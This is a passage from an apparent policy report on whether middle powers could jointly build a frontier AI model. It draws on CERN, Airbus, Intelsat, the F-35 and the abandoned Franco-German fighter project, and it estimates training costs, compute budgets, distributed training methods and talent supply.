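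Frazier also thinks CERN had a much clearer purpose than an AI institute would. Physicists might argue about how big a collider should be, but they agreed on what it was for. An AI institute would first have to decide whether to only test other people's models or also develop ways to make them safer, and each addition to its mission could deter some members. Because CERN did neither military nor commercial work, its members had no revenue to argue over and little reason to hold back their best people.

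Several of CERN's members closed their own particle physics laboratories over time and sent the money and staff to Geneva. Frazier's strongest point is that countries seem unlikely to do the same in AI, where South Korea was aiming to become one of the top three powers and France was paying to create national champions. Even close allies limit their cooperation, and he notes that American law keeps Japanese citizens out of some sensitive research. These objections are stronger for a frontier model than for the risk research he was writing about, because a model is worth more to whoever controls it.

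Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, read the same history in the opposite way to Frazier, whom they don't mention. They see Europe's position in AI as much like its position in physics after the Second World War. Its best scientists are leaving for America, it depends on others for a vital technology, and no European country can catch up alone. They think CERN's model would work again if governments copied it properly.

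They mean a treaty and public funding, but also money guaranteed for decades and independence from the European Commission. Each country would send a scientist and an official to the governing council. Researchers would spend time at the laboratory's one main site and take what they learned home. Irgens and Hoos had already complained in 2023 that the Commission spread its AI money over many modest projects, in effect handing it back to the member states.

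Other scientists doubt that AI research needs a central site. The EU's scientific advisers proposed a distributed institute for AI in science, and Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* reports that they found no consensus among scientists on the question. Hoos objected that an ambitious project needs "a visible focal point". He is probably right about training a frontier model, whether or not the researchers need a central site.

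The weakness in Hoos and Irgens's case is what they expect such a laboratory to achieve. CERN made Europe excellent at particle physics, but they present it as the answer to Europe's need for a grasp of atomic technology, which they say was necessary for independence. CERN's founders deliberately avoided that technology, and Britain and France developed their reactors and bombs through national programmes.

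The World Wide Web is cited as one of CERN's successes, but it is also a weak example for a project meant to make Europe more independent. CERN gave the technology away in 1993, and the world gained enormously, but American companies built most of the largest businesses on it. An AI laboratory that followed CERN's publication rules could share its work as freely and still do little for Europe's independence.

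The Centre for Future Generations also cites CERN as a precedent, but its plan follows CERN's model much less closely. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests that members hold shares and receive dividends, that the most sensitive work stay secret, and that the laboratory have up to five campuses. Its *Building CERN for AI* recommends an EU Joint Undertaking, a kind of partnership that EU law already provides for, instead of a new treaty.

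These changes answer several of Frazier's objections, since they are designed to manage AI's commercial and military value. But they also make CERN's record less relevant. CERN has succeeded for seventy years without paying dividends or keeping secrets, which is little evidence that a project doing both would work.

### The differences that matter most

Military use is the greatest obstacle to a project that includes rivals. It matters less for a group of middle powers that are mostly allies, since they already share weapons programmes and some intelligence. They would need stricter security than CERN has and might have to exclude some researchers, but neither would make a joint project pointless.

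Commercial value causes more trouble among friendly countries. Six countries founded Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear power together, and five of them had also helped found CERN. Nuclear power promised profits and contracts, and the members soon preferred their own reactor designs and manufacturers. By the late 1960s they could no longer agree on a multi-year joint research programme and had to fund it a year at a time. Meanwhile CERN, backed by many of the same governments, was planning a much larger accelerator. One comparison isn't conclusive, and nuclear power differed from particle physics in other ways too, but frontier AI is clearly more like nuclear power than particle physics.

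Commercial value also helps in one respect, because it gives governments and investors a stronger reason to pay. EFAI's partners have promised to put €800 million of private money into AI, which nobody would do for a particle collider. So profits need not prevent a joint project, provided the partners agree early on how to divide them.

Pace and ageing hardware are harder to deal with, because they would hurt the project even if every member behaved well. CERN's Proton Synchrotron, built in 1959, still feeds particles into the laboratory's newer machines. Because its equipment lasts, CERN has been able to use its steady income to build up a stock over decades. The most a laboratory can build up is its yearly spending on equipment multiplied by the number of years the equipment lasts. At €1 billion a year, equipment that lasts 40 years can build up to €40 billion, while AI chips that last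 five years can only reach €5 billion.

That is roughly the planned cost of one gigafactory. A laboratory with CERN's income could therefore keep about one such site up to date, with a few hundred million euros left each year for staff, electricity and everything else. In ten years it would still have about 100,000 modern chips, while the leading companies would probably have many times more. Guaranteed funding, the feature of CERN that Hoos and Irgens value most, would keep the laboratory running but would not be enough to keep it near the frontier. Its members would also have to agree in advance to raise their contributions as fast as costs grew. CERN's members committed early on to automatic yearly increases, as Frazier notes, but a frontier AI laboratory would need far steeper ones.

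## What do Airbus, Intelsat and joint fighter jets show?

Some advocates look for precedents in industry rather than science, because a business can spend more as its sales grow, unlike a laboratory with fixed contributions. A frontier model is a product with competitors and paying customers, and governments have built such products together before. The results range from Airbus, now the world's largest maker of airliners, to a joint fighter jet that France and Germany abandoned in June 2026.

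### How Airbus began

In the 1960s American companies dominated the market for jet airliners, and European manufacturers each built their own models, but too few to cover the development costs. Ministers from France, Britain and West Germany agreed in July 1967 to develop an airliner together. A memorandum that September gave France and Britain 37.5% of the work each and West Germany 25%, with the French company Sud Aviation in the lead, according to *Trouble and strife*, part of Airbus's account of its own history.

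Rolls-Royce had promised a new engine for the aircraft, the A300, but put its money into a different engine for an American customer. Roger Béteille, who led the engineering, secretly designed a smaller A300 that could use engines already on the market. That made the aircraft cheaper, but it also meant that Britain would no longer get the engine contract. The British government was already paying heavily for Concorde, the supersonic airliner it was building with France, and it lost interest in Airbus and withdrew in 1969. It had been open to joint aircraft projects in general, and Lynch and Johnman's *Technological Non-Co-operation* describes a British proposal to France for joint production as early as February 1965.

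West Germany wanted to rebuild an aircraft industry that the war had destroyed, so it offered to pay up to half the cost if France did the same. The British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor and spent £35 million of its own money on tools for the wings. It needed about another £35 million for other work, and the West German government helped with a loan. An AI consortium could lose a founder in the same way, for instance if a government learned that its national company would not be training the model. The consortium would then need another partner as eager as West Germany was.

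Béteille divided the work by what each partner did well. The French made the cockpit and controls, Hawker Siddeley the wings, and the Germans most of the fuselage, while the Dutch and later the Spanish made smaller parts. His colleague Felix Kracht insisted that the partners do each task "once, and in a single place". Airbus satisfied the demand for fair return by giving every country factories and jobs, but it didn't split single components among several countries as ITER did.

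An AI project could divide some of its work this way, with one country preparing data and another doing the testing. The main training run is harder to divide. Whoever runs it learns the most, and a country that only prepares data might feel it had paid for others to gain the expertise.

Airbus's A300 competed with Boeing's aircraft but first flew with engines from the American company General Electric, much as a joint AI model would run on American chips. The US government sometimes interfered with the sharing of engine technology. In 1972 it stopped General Electric from sharing the core of a new engine with the French company Snecma, then allowed the collaboration a year later on condition that the core be built in the United States. That engine later powered many Airbus aircraft. The precedent is mildly encouraging for an AI consortium, although jet engines, unlike AI chips, were not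 rationed.

### From consortium to company

The partners set up a consortium, Airbus Industrie, in 1970. It sold the aircraft, while the member companies kept their own factories. British Aerospace joined in 1979 with 20%, which left the French and German members with 37.9% each, according to *History of Airbus*, and Spain's CASA with the rest.

Each member co-owned the consortium and also supplied it with parts. As an owner, it wanted parts to be cheap, but as a supplier, it earned more by charging more for its own, and it did not have to show the other members what those parts cost to make. A shared AI laboratory that paid its members for computing time would have the same problem, because each government would know the cost of its own supercomputer better than its partners would.

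Governments financed most of the development with loans that Airbus repaid through a charge on each aircraft it sold. If an aircraft sold badly, the governments lost money. Germany, for example, lent €942 million for the A380, a giant airliner, and Airbus had repaid only about a third when it decided in 2019 to cancel the plane because too few airlines wanted it. Boeing and the American government long complained that these loans were subsidies. The United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2004, and in 2019 it won the right to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. It could also use tariffs to retaliate against a joint AI model.

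Airbus needed the governments' patience. It won no new orders between December 1975 and May 1977, and broke into the American market only after lending four aircraft to Eastern Air Lines for six months. It took about twenty years to report a profit, and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. By 1989 the governments had committed about $13.5 billion, according to an estimate by the consultancy Gellman Research Associates for the US Commerce Department.

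The French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000, and Airbus became a single company the next year, with Britain's BAE Systems keeping a fifth of it until 2006. A single management team could now see all the costs and decide who made what. But the national teams kept some of their old habits. In 2006 engineers found that wiring for the A380 didn't fit, partly because the German and French design teams had used different versions of the same software, and the repairs delayed deliveries by about two years.

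### The "Airbus for AI" proposal

*Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes that middle powers combine their existing AI efforts in a "Public AI Company". Joshua Tan and Brandon Jackson of the research group Metagov wrote the brief with Robin Berjon, an independent researcher, and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle. Each country would choose a member organisation, which could be a private firm such as Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The company would do the main training runs and sell one product under a shared brand. The national members would adapt the model to their own languages and run it in their own data centres, much as national airlines fly aircraft they buy from Airbus.

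Tan and colleagues think research consortia, including OpenEuroLLM and the proposed CERN for AI, have the wrong incentives, because nobody in them has to make something people want to use. They also point out that a good model isn't enough. In mid-2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market.

They would start with at most four laboratories. A team of ten could build a first product in three months with about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Germany's Jupiter supercomputer could supply in a little over four hours. Good open models already exist, so the company would first build a service on those and train its own later. This is sensible because it would show whether there are customers before anyone spends billions, though it would show much less about whether the partners could train a frontier model or agree to pay for one.

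Tan and colleagues would also rule out permanent national quotas and agree in advance on milestones and on how to close the company if it fails. Airbus had neither protection at the start. But Tan and colleagues expect member governments to favour their own companies, and a rule against quotas will work only if those governments keep to it when a contract goes to a foreign company.

The greatest weakness of the comparison is that airliners stay on sale much longer than AI models. Airbus built the A300 until 2007 and still sells updated versions of the A320, which entered service in 1988. Suppose a product costs €2 billion to develop and earns €400 million a year after running costs. An airliner would recover its development cost in five years and might then earn money for another twenty-five, but an AI model that customers abandon after one year would recover only a fifth of it. The A300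 also went through a period in the 1970s without new customers, and a frontier model would have become obsolete in that time.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, which contrasts aircraft programmes lasting decades with AI releases every quarter. They conclude that the company would have to work more like a research laboratory than a traditional manufacturer. Airbus's history partly answers the problem, since it reused the A300's fuselage design in later aircraft. An AI company likewise keeps its staff, data and subscribers when it replaces a model, although it still has to pay for the next training run.

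Airbus also had customers that governments could influence. Its first customer, Air France, belonged to the French state. Tan and colleagues hope that governments will promise to buy the AI company's services, but they accept that most AI users are scattered among businesses and households, where such promises have little effect.

Unlike Airbus, the company would have to earn money from a product it might give away. A Taipei Times article that Tan co-wrote (2025) calls for an international laboratory that trains open-source models and makes them freely available. The brief itself warns that open source is "not a business model". The company could charge for running the models, but then it would compete with cloud providers that could run the same models without having paid to train them.

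The largest American technology companies have since raised their spending on data centres, which weakens one argument in the brief. The brief described investors' money for frontier training as starting to taper off, which would have left an opening for a public company.

### Intelsat

Airbus brought together countries that were behind the United States in building airliners, while Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, began as a project of the United States, which led in satellite communications.

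In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries signed interim agreements to own the satellites together. Each country's share of the costs and votes depended on its expected international telephone traffic. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier, held the American share of 61% and managed the system. New members would reduce its share, but never below 50.6%. Important decisions needed Comsat's consent plus at least 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the United States could block any decision but couldn't make the important ones alone.

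The first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, eight months after the signing. By July 1969 the system covered the world. American companies won most of the contracts, because Intelsat chose suppliers on price and quality and considered a member's share only when bids were otherwise comparable. European governments resented paying to strengthen American industry, but the satellites arrived on time.

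The members had agreed to negotiate permanent terms by the end of the decade. Talks began in 1969 and led to new agreements in August 1971, which took effect in February 1973. These tied each member's share to its actual use of the satellites and adjusted it regularly. No country could have more than 40% of the votes on the governing board, and an international staff gradually took over management from Comsat. As other countries made more calls by satellite, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s.

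Forethought bases its proposal for a US-led project on Intelsat because the United States accepted partners in a strategic technology that it dominated, and got most of the votes in return. Intelsat's interim agreement also let everyone start quickly without fixing the terms forever. Forethought would do the same for AI, with permanent terms to follow within five years of the project developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It also observes that allies who ask for little don't need a very credible threat to go elsewhere, and cites the founding of Intelsat as an example.

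The United States needed foreign partners for satellites in a way that it doesn't for AI. A satellite telephone call needed a ground station at each end, so an American satellite was of little use for calling France unless the French cooperated. An American AI model works without French cooperation. A country could stay out of a satellite system simply by not building a ground station, whereas withholding ASML's chipmaking machines from the United States would be an act of economic conflict.

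The later dilution of American control over Intelsat would also be harder to repeat. In 1971 the other members still had traffic to offer and could threaten to build their own satellites. If a joint project succeeded in building AGI, the country that controlled most of it might need its partners less than ever, just when it was supposed to negotiate permanent terms. Forethought's plan would keep the American share at 52% until those negotiations. Partners would be safer if the founding treaty reduced that share automatically.

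Tying payments to use could still help middle powers. If Poland accounted for a tenth of the computing used to run a joint model, it would pay a tenth of the cost of training the next one, and nobody could accuse it of free-riding. The partners would need to measure use honestly, which is easy on shared machines but harder when each country runs its own copy.

Intelsat's members also had to accept limits on competing with it. When France and Germany built the Symphonie communications satellite, the United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only if they used it for experiments and not for business. European governments were already planning their own rocket, and the episode strengthened the case for Ariane, which first flew in 1979. An AI project might produce the same reaction if it bans its members from training frontier models elsewhere, as Forethought's would unless they got special approval.

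### The F-35

Belfield thinks frontier AI is too sensitive for the United States to build with China, so he takes a military project, the F-35, as his model rather than the science projects. The American company Lockheed Martin has developed this fighter jet since 2001 with money from American allies.

The allies joined in three tiers. Britain, alone in the top tier, paid about $2 billion towards development. Italy and the Netherlands were in the middle tier. Canada, Australia, Denmark, Norway and Turkey were in the bottom tier, paying less and having less influence. According to Belfield, the tiers differed in how much technology partners received, which contracts their companies could bid for and how early they got aircraft. The American government made the final decisions.

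Partners had no guaranteed share of the work. Their companies had to bid for it, and some did very well. British firms make about 15% of each aircraft by value, although Britain plans to buy only a small fraction of the total. Bidding avoided much of the bargaining over fair return, but it worked because the American government could overrule anyone who complained.

Lockheed Martin has delivered well over 1,000 F-35s, but the project ran years late and far over budget, as Belfield acknowledges. He puts its initial research and development cost at $400 billion, but that is closer to what the United States expected to pay for development and all its aircraft together. Development alone cost a small part of that.

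The F-35 partners got a better aircraft than most could have built, but they did not get control over it. The United States has refused to give them the full source code, even after Britain threatened to leave the programme in 2006. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkish companies made hundreds of parts for the aircraft and Turkey had paid for jets it never received.

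An AI project on these lines would give allies work for their companies and early access to frontier models, but it wouldn't protect them against a repeat of the June 2026 cut-off. F-35 owners can at least keep flying for a while without American spare parts. For similar protection, allies would need their own copies of the models' weights, which is what the United States would be most reluctant to give them.

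### The fighter that France and Germany gave up

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System, or FCAS, in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They wanted a fighter that would work with drones and replace their current jets from about 2040, at a cost of around €100 billion.

The French manufacturer Dassault was supposed to lead the work on the fighter, but the three countries divided the work roughly into thirds. Because Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, Dassault had only about half as much of the work as Airbus. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Dassault demanded much more control, and that the companies also fought over intellectual property and over what the aircraft had to do. Dassault had built France's current fighter, the Rafale, without foreign partners, so it did not depend on a deal.

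The French and German governments found it hard to impose a compromise. RUSI's *FCAS* describes President Macron as politically weak, with limited influence over Dassault. It adds that Chancellor Merz governed with a party from Bavaria, which has most of Germany's combat aircraft industry. Macron and Merz gave up on the fighter in June 2026. The French presidency, quoted by Euronews (2026), said Germany saw no way to press the companies further.

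Merz had earlier blamed the requirements, according to TWZ's *Franco-German Future Fighter Effort Collapses Over Irreconcilable Differences*. France needs a jet that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany doesn't. AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) reports that by June a German official was saying the companies could not agree. Both explanations are probably right, but France's needs were already known in 2017, so the partners could have settled the requirements or decided against the project before they started.

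France had left an earlier joint fighter project in 1985 over much the same questions of leadership and carrier landings, and built the Rafale instead. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain went on to build the Eurofighter, with a final assembly line in each country. They based work shares on how many aircraft each planned to buy, so when Germany cut its order from 250 to 180, they had to renegotiate the shares. The Eurofighter entered service in 2003, years late.

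Partners' differing requirements should matter less in AI than in fighter jets. Engineers can adapt one general model for both a French ministry and a German factory, but they can't make a heavy fighter light once it is built. Partners would still disagree about military uses and about what the model should refuse to do, and some might want a small, cheap model while others wanted the largest possible one.

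The partners saved part of FCAS. Großwald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years* reports that Airbus, Thales and Indra will continue work on the "combat cloud", a network that connects aircraft and drones, while Dassault builds a French fighter alone. A network is easier to share than a fighter because each country can connect its own aircraft to it. Partners in an AI project who failed to agree on one model might still share data, testing tools and technical standards.

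As of early December 2026, Germany still has no replacement for the joint fighter. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027, according to aero.de's *Pistorius* (2026). Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme, in which Britain, Italy and Japan plan to have a fighter by 2035. But *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision* (Prior, 2026) reports that those countries' companies have already divided the production work. The alternative is to develop a new aircraft with Sweden, which would not be ready before 2040. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) describes a ministry paper said to favour Sweden and Spain. Germany might meanwhile buy more F-35s, in which case the failure of a European project would have made it more dependent on the United States.

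### Why some consortia delivered and others stalled

| Project | Could the strongest partner manage alone? | Who could settle disputes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Not at a price it would pay | A lead company, later a single management | Overtook Boeing after more than thirty years |
| Intelsat | No; it needed ground stations abroad | Comsat at first, then weighted votes | Worldwide service within five years |
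| F-35 | Yes, but allies shared the cost | The American government | Over 1,000 aircraft, late and over budget |
| Eurofighter | Possibly, at much greater cost | Four governments by agreement | In service, years late |
| FCAS | Yes; Dassault had done it before | Nobody in practice | Joint fighter abandoned |

The projects that delivered most had someone who could settle disputes and partners who would lose a lot by leaving, and FCAS had neither. Equal shares alone did not cause that failure, since France and Germany were equal partners in Airbus after 1969. The Global Combat Air Programme will be a useful test of equal shares, because its three partners each own a third of the company designing the fighter. They have kept to schedule so far but have not yet delivered an aircraft.

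An AI consortium of middle powers would have one advantage over FCAS. No European or Japanese company has built a leading frontier model alone, so even Mistral has more to gain from partners than Dassault did. But if the consortium succeeded, a company that had learned to train frontier models at public expense might prefer to continue without its partners. The founders would therefore have to settle who owns the methods and the weights before the first training run, while they still need each other.

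## Could a pooled project afford and train a frontier model?

A group of middle powers could probably pay for one frontier training run. But the experiments before it and the larger runs that must follow cost far more, and no budget that supporters have proposed would let the group keep up with the leading companies for long.

### What a run costs, and what a company costs

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had one of the most expensive training runs with a public estimate. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost at $480 million, a figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of the industry. It covers electricity and a share of the chips' price, based on how much of their working life the run used, but not salaries. A developer also needs access to the whole computing cluster, and the hardware for the previous model, Grok 3, cost about $3 billion.

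Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of the leading training run grows 2.4-fold a year, the average from 2016 to 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5-fold, which would make the cost in 2028 much higher. The higher rate is consistent with two other figures on the same page. Compute in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 49%, so spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

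| Year | Leading run, growing 2.4-fold | Leading run, growing 3.5-fold | Hardware for the largest machine, growing 1.9-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $5.9 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The figures in the later rows are uncertain. In 2024 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expected training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, while Belfield's range for 2028 was $1–10 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Growth may have slowed, or the chart may miss the most expensive runs, since companies seldom publish what they spend.

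The final run is also a small part of what a frontier company pays for. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 and is growing fourfold a year. In those three months, Anthropic spent about as much on compute as it had expected to spend on everything in 2025. It had projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for that year, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, which implies total costs of about $9.7 billion.

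Much of this compute serves customers, and a joint project could leave that part to its members, with each country paying for its own use of the model. Experiments are harder to avoid. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a final run takes a fifth of a laboratory's research compute, a $1.7 billion run comes with $6.8 billion of experiments. A consortium that budgeted only for the run would train its model with untested methods.

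### What €31.5 billion would buy

The Centre for Future Generations made the most detailed public budget for a European project in 2024. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues asked for €30–35 billion over three years and itemised €31.5 billion of it:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
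| 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other running costs | €1 billion |

(Their stated assumptions about electricity give a bill nearer €0.9 billion, but in a total this size the difference hardly matters.)

Each superchip contains two AI chips, each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the order would have equalled about a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, but if Europe had placed the order in 2024 and received the machines on time, its laboratory would have had about as much computing power as Meta's, so the centre's price for entering the race was realistic.

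The same sum would make the project less competitive now. It comes to about $12 billion a year, while Anthropic is spending on compute at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI did, about $20 billion of that goes to research. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so the plan's €24.5 billion for hardware and buildings would pay for about three quarters of one. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

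Construction time makes the problem worse. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes 2.1 years to build. On the current trend, the compute used in frontier training runs would grow almost thirtyfold in that time. A project could rent chips while it waited. Abecassis and colleagues accept this as a way to begin, but warn that renting from foreign owners brings back the dependence the project is supposed to end.

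Juijn and colleagues argue that spending a lot is the cautious choice. In a market where the best product takes most of the customers, a project half the size may earn almost nothing, and if a large project fails, its owners can rent out the chips. They illustrate this with a curve based on numbers they acknowledge are invented. The argument is plausible for a commercial model but much weaker for a laboratory that wants to do research or have a fallback if access is cut off, because a second-best model would still be useful for those purposes.

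### How many machines the middle powers have

The Oxford memo counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. Abecassis and colleagues took these numbers from Epoch AI's data on known AI clusters, and the totals are far too low. Two months later, OpenAI alone used more chips than the memo gives for the entire United States. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would put the world total between 12 and 17 million. The national shares may still be roughly right, in which case the six countries had several hundred thousand chips.

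However, many of those chips would not be available to a joint project. Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States "controls" about 75% of the world's compute, but Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy cite the same Epoch AI data as the share located in the United States. In a count by location, an American company's data centre in Frankfurt is listed as German, but the German government can't contribute it.

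Even 79,000 chips would be enough for one serious training run. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% use, together they could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a little over half of what Grok 4 took. A single gigafactory with 100,000 newer chips could exceed Grok 4 in the same time. But bidding for the gigafactories opened only in July 2026, so with normal building times none is likely to be running at full size before the second half of 2028. By then, three years of fivefold annual growth would have made the largest runs 125 times as big as Grok 4's. Abecassis and colleagues put a similar conclusion more gently, saying that existing and planned machines could probably produce frontier models for a few years, but that keeping up would probably take much more money.

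### What 100 million GPU-hours would train

EFAI's compute makes a good worked example, if the 100 million GPU-hours a year that Le Fil IA reports is right. That is the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running all year. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, and 40% use is a reasonable assumption for a large run. The total is

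100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Epoch AI has estimated the compute used to train most of the large models released up to mid-2025 and gives an approximate figure for Grok 4.

| Model | Released | Operations in training | EFAI's yearly total compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7 times as much |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Almost 4 times as much |
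| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Just under a third |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Just over a quarter |

A run of this size would have been the largest in the world in 2024. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The companies haven't published the training compute of their late-2026 models. If the trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest runs now use around 5 × 10²⁷ operations, about 35 times EFAI's yearly total.

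The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because nobody would use the whole allotment on a single run. Epoch AI reports that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, since a developer who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake them. And if EFAI used 70% of its hours on experiments, the final run would be only slightly larger than Llama 3.1 405B's. The estimate could still be too low, because an hour on a newer chip is equivalent to about two and a half hours on an H100, and training with less precise numbers can nearly double the speed again. With the best hardware, EFAI might match Grok 4.

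The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and could deliver EFAI's yearly allotment of computing in under three days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 runs of GPT-4's size a month by the end of 2027. That site would then need less than a day to deliver EFAI's yearly allotment.

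EFAI's hours would be more than enough for the model the EU has already commissioned. Petryszyn (2026), in *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*, reports that the Frontier AI Grand Challenge required more than 400 billion parameters (weights), and that Italy's Domyn leads the winning consortium, which includes Germany's Fraunhofer society. The Commission says the world's most advanced systems are of similar size, but Llama 3.1 already had 405 billion parameters in 2024, and newer models have gained at least as much from better data and longer training as from size.

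### Can computers in several countries train one model?

Developers normally train a large model synchronously. They put copies of it on many groups of chips and give each group different text. Each group computes how the weights should change to predict its text better. The groups then average their changes, and every copy applies the average before the next step begins. A step takes a few seconds, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

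Sending data between countries can take far longer than the calculation. The changes to a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, or 6.4 trillion bits. Sending them at 10 gigabits a second takes 640 seconds. If a step takes 10 seconds to calculate, the chips are idle more than 98% of the time.

Partners can buy a faster line, and at 400 gigabits a second the same transfer takes 16 seconds. In 2023 Google trained its Gemini Ultra model synchronously across several data centres linked by its own network. Distance itself matters little, since a signal crosses Europe in a few hundredths of a second.

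The sites can also send less data. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps without contacting the others. The sites then share only the total change to their copies since the last exchange, average those changes, and resume training from the same updated model. In the example, each site would calculate for 5,000 seconds and send for 640, so its chips would be busy 89% of the time. A later version sends the changes at lower precision, which cuts the 640 seconds to 160. It also transmits one part of the model while the chips continue to work on it, which removes most of the remaining wait.

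The copies may drift apart between averaging steps, making their average worse than the model synchronous training would have produced. In the first experiments, eight copies did as well as synchronous training while communicating 500 times less, but those models had at most 400 million parameters. A 2025 follow-up tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the penalty for using several sites shrank as the models grew, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a large model.

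Full training runs have followed. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using machines on three continents, and kept the chips busy 83% of the time. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that it had trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Covenant-72B, also from 2026, has 72 billion parameters and is one of the largest models trained over the ordinary internet. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the training lost only about 6% of its computing time to communication.

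These losses are small, but the models are also small by frontier standards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B needed about 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works at the frontier. Prime Intellect itself used a single cluster of 512 chips when it made a model of over 100 billion parameters in 2025. DiLoCo also requires every site to be big enough to train the whole model at a useful speed, so it suits three or four large centres better than thirty university machines.

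In 2024, Juijn and colleagues rejected a widely spread project because slow communication would make training too inefficient. They proposed at most five campuses with very fast links. The newer results weaken their argument about slow communication more than their recommendation to use only a few campuses. Abecassis and colleagues also want a few core sites, but think concentrating the compute brings only "marginal performance advantages".

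A modest loss of efficiency may be worth accepting for a quicker agreement. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, losing 10% of the computing time raises the bill about as much as a one-month delay. Partners who would otherwise spend two years arguing over one site, as the governments behind the fusion experiment JET did, would do better to build in three countries and accept the loss. The leading companies may also improve the technique, because Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, after which developers can scale them up only by using more chips, possibly spread over more clusters.

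The collaboration between France's GENCI and the University of Bristol is less advanced than its supporters suggest. Abecassis and colleagues write that it shows countries can already pool compute without centralising sensitive data. They make a similar claim in their OECD essay, but write there that the collaboration "will focus on" such techniques, which suggests that most of the work lay ahead. Neither text mentions a model that the partners have trained. Federated learning works much like DiLoCo, but its purpose is to keep data where it is. This makes training harder, because French and British hospital records differ, and copies of a model that learn from different data diverge faster. The model updates that sites share can also reveal information about the underlying data. Most of the text for a general model is public, so a joint project could send the same mixture to every site and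 use federated methods only for the sensitive part.

### Would the people come?

Abecassis and colleagues observe that Meta had plenty of compute and data but still struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. They think a joint project could "call home" a large share of the field, citing as evidence that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties outside the United States and China.

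To get this number, they took the 100 most-cited people who label themselves "machine learning" on Google Scholar, an index of academic papers, on 25 October 2025, and counted everyone who worked outside the two countries or had come from outside them. The figure includes people who moved to California long ago and people from countries that would never join. Citations also build up over a career, so they favour senior academics over the engineers, most of whom publish little, who have recently kept 50,000 chips working on one job. The count does show that the United States relies heavily on people from elsewhere, but it can't show how many of them would leave, or for what.

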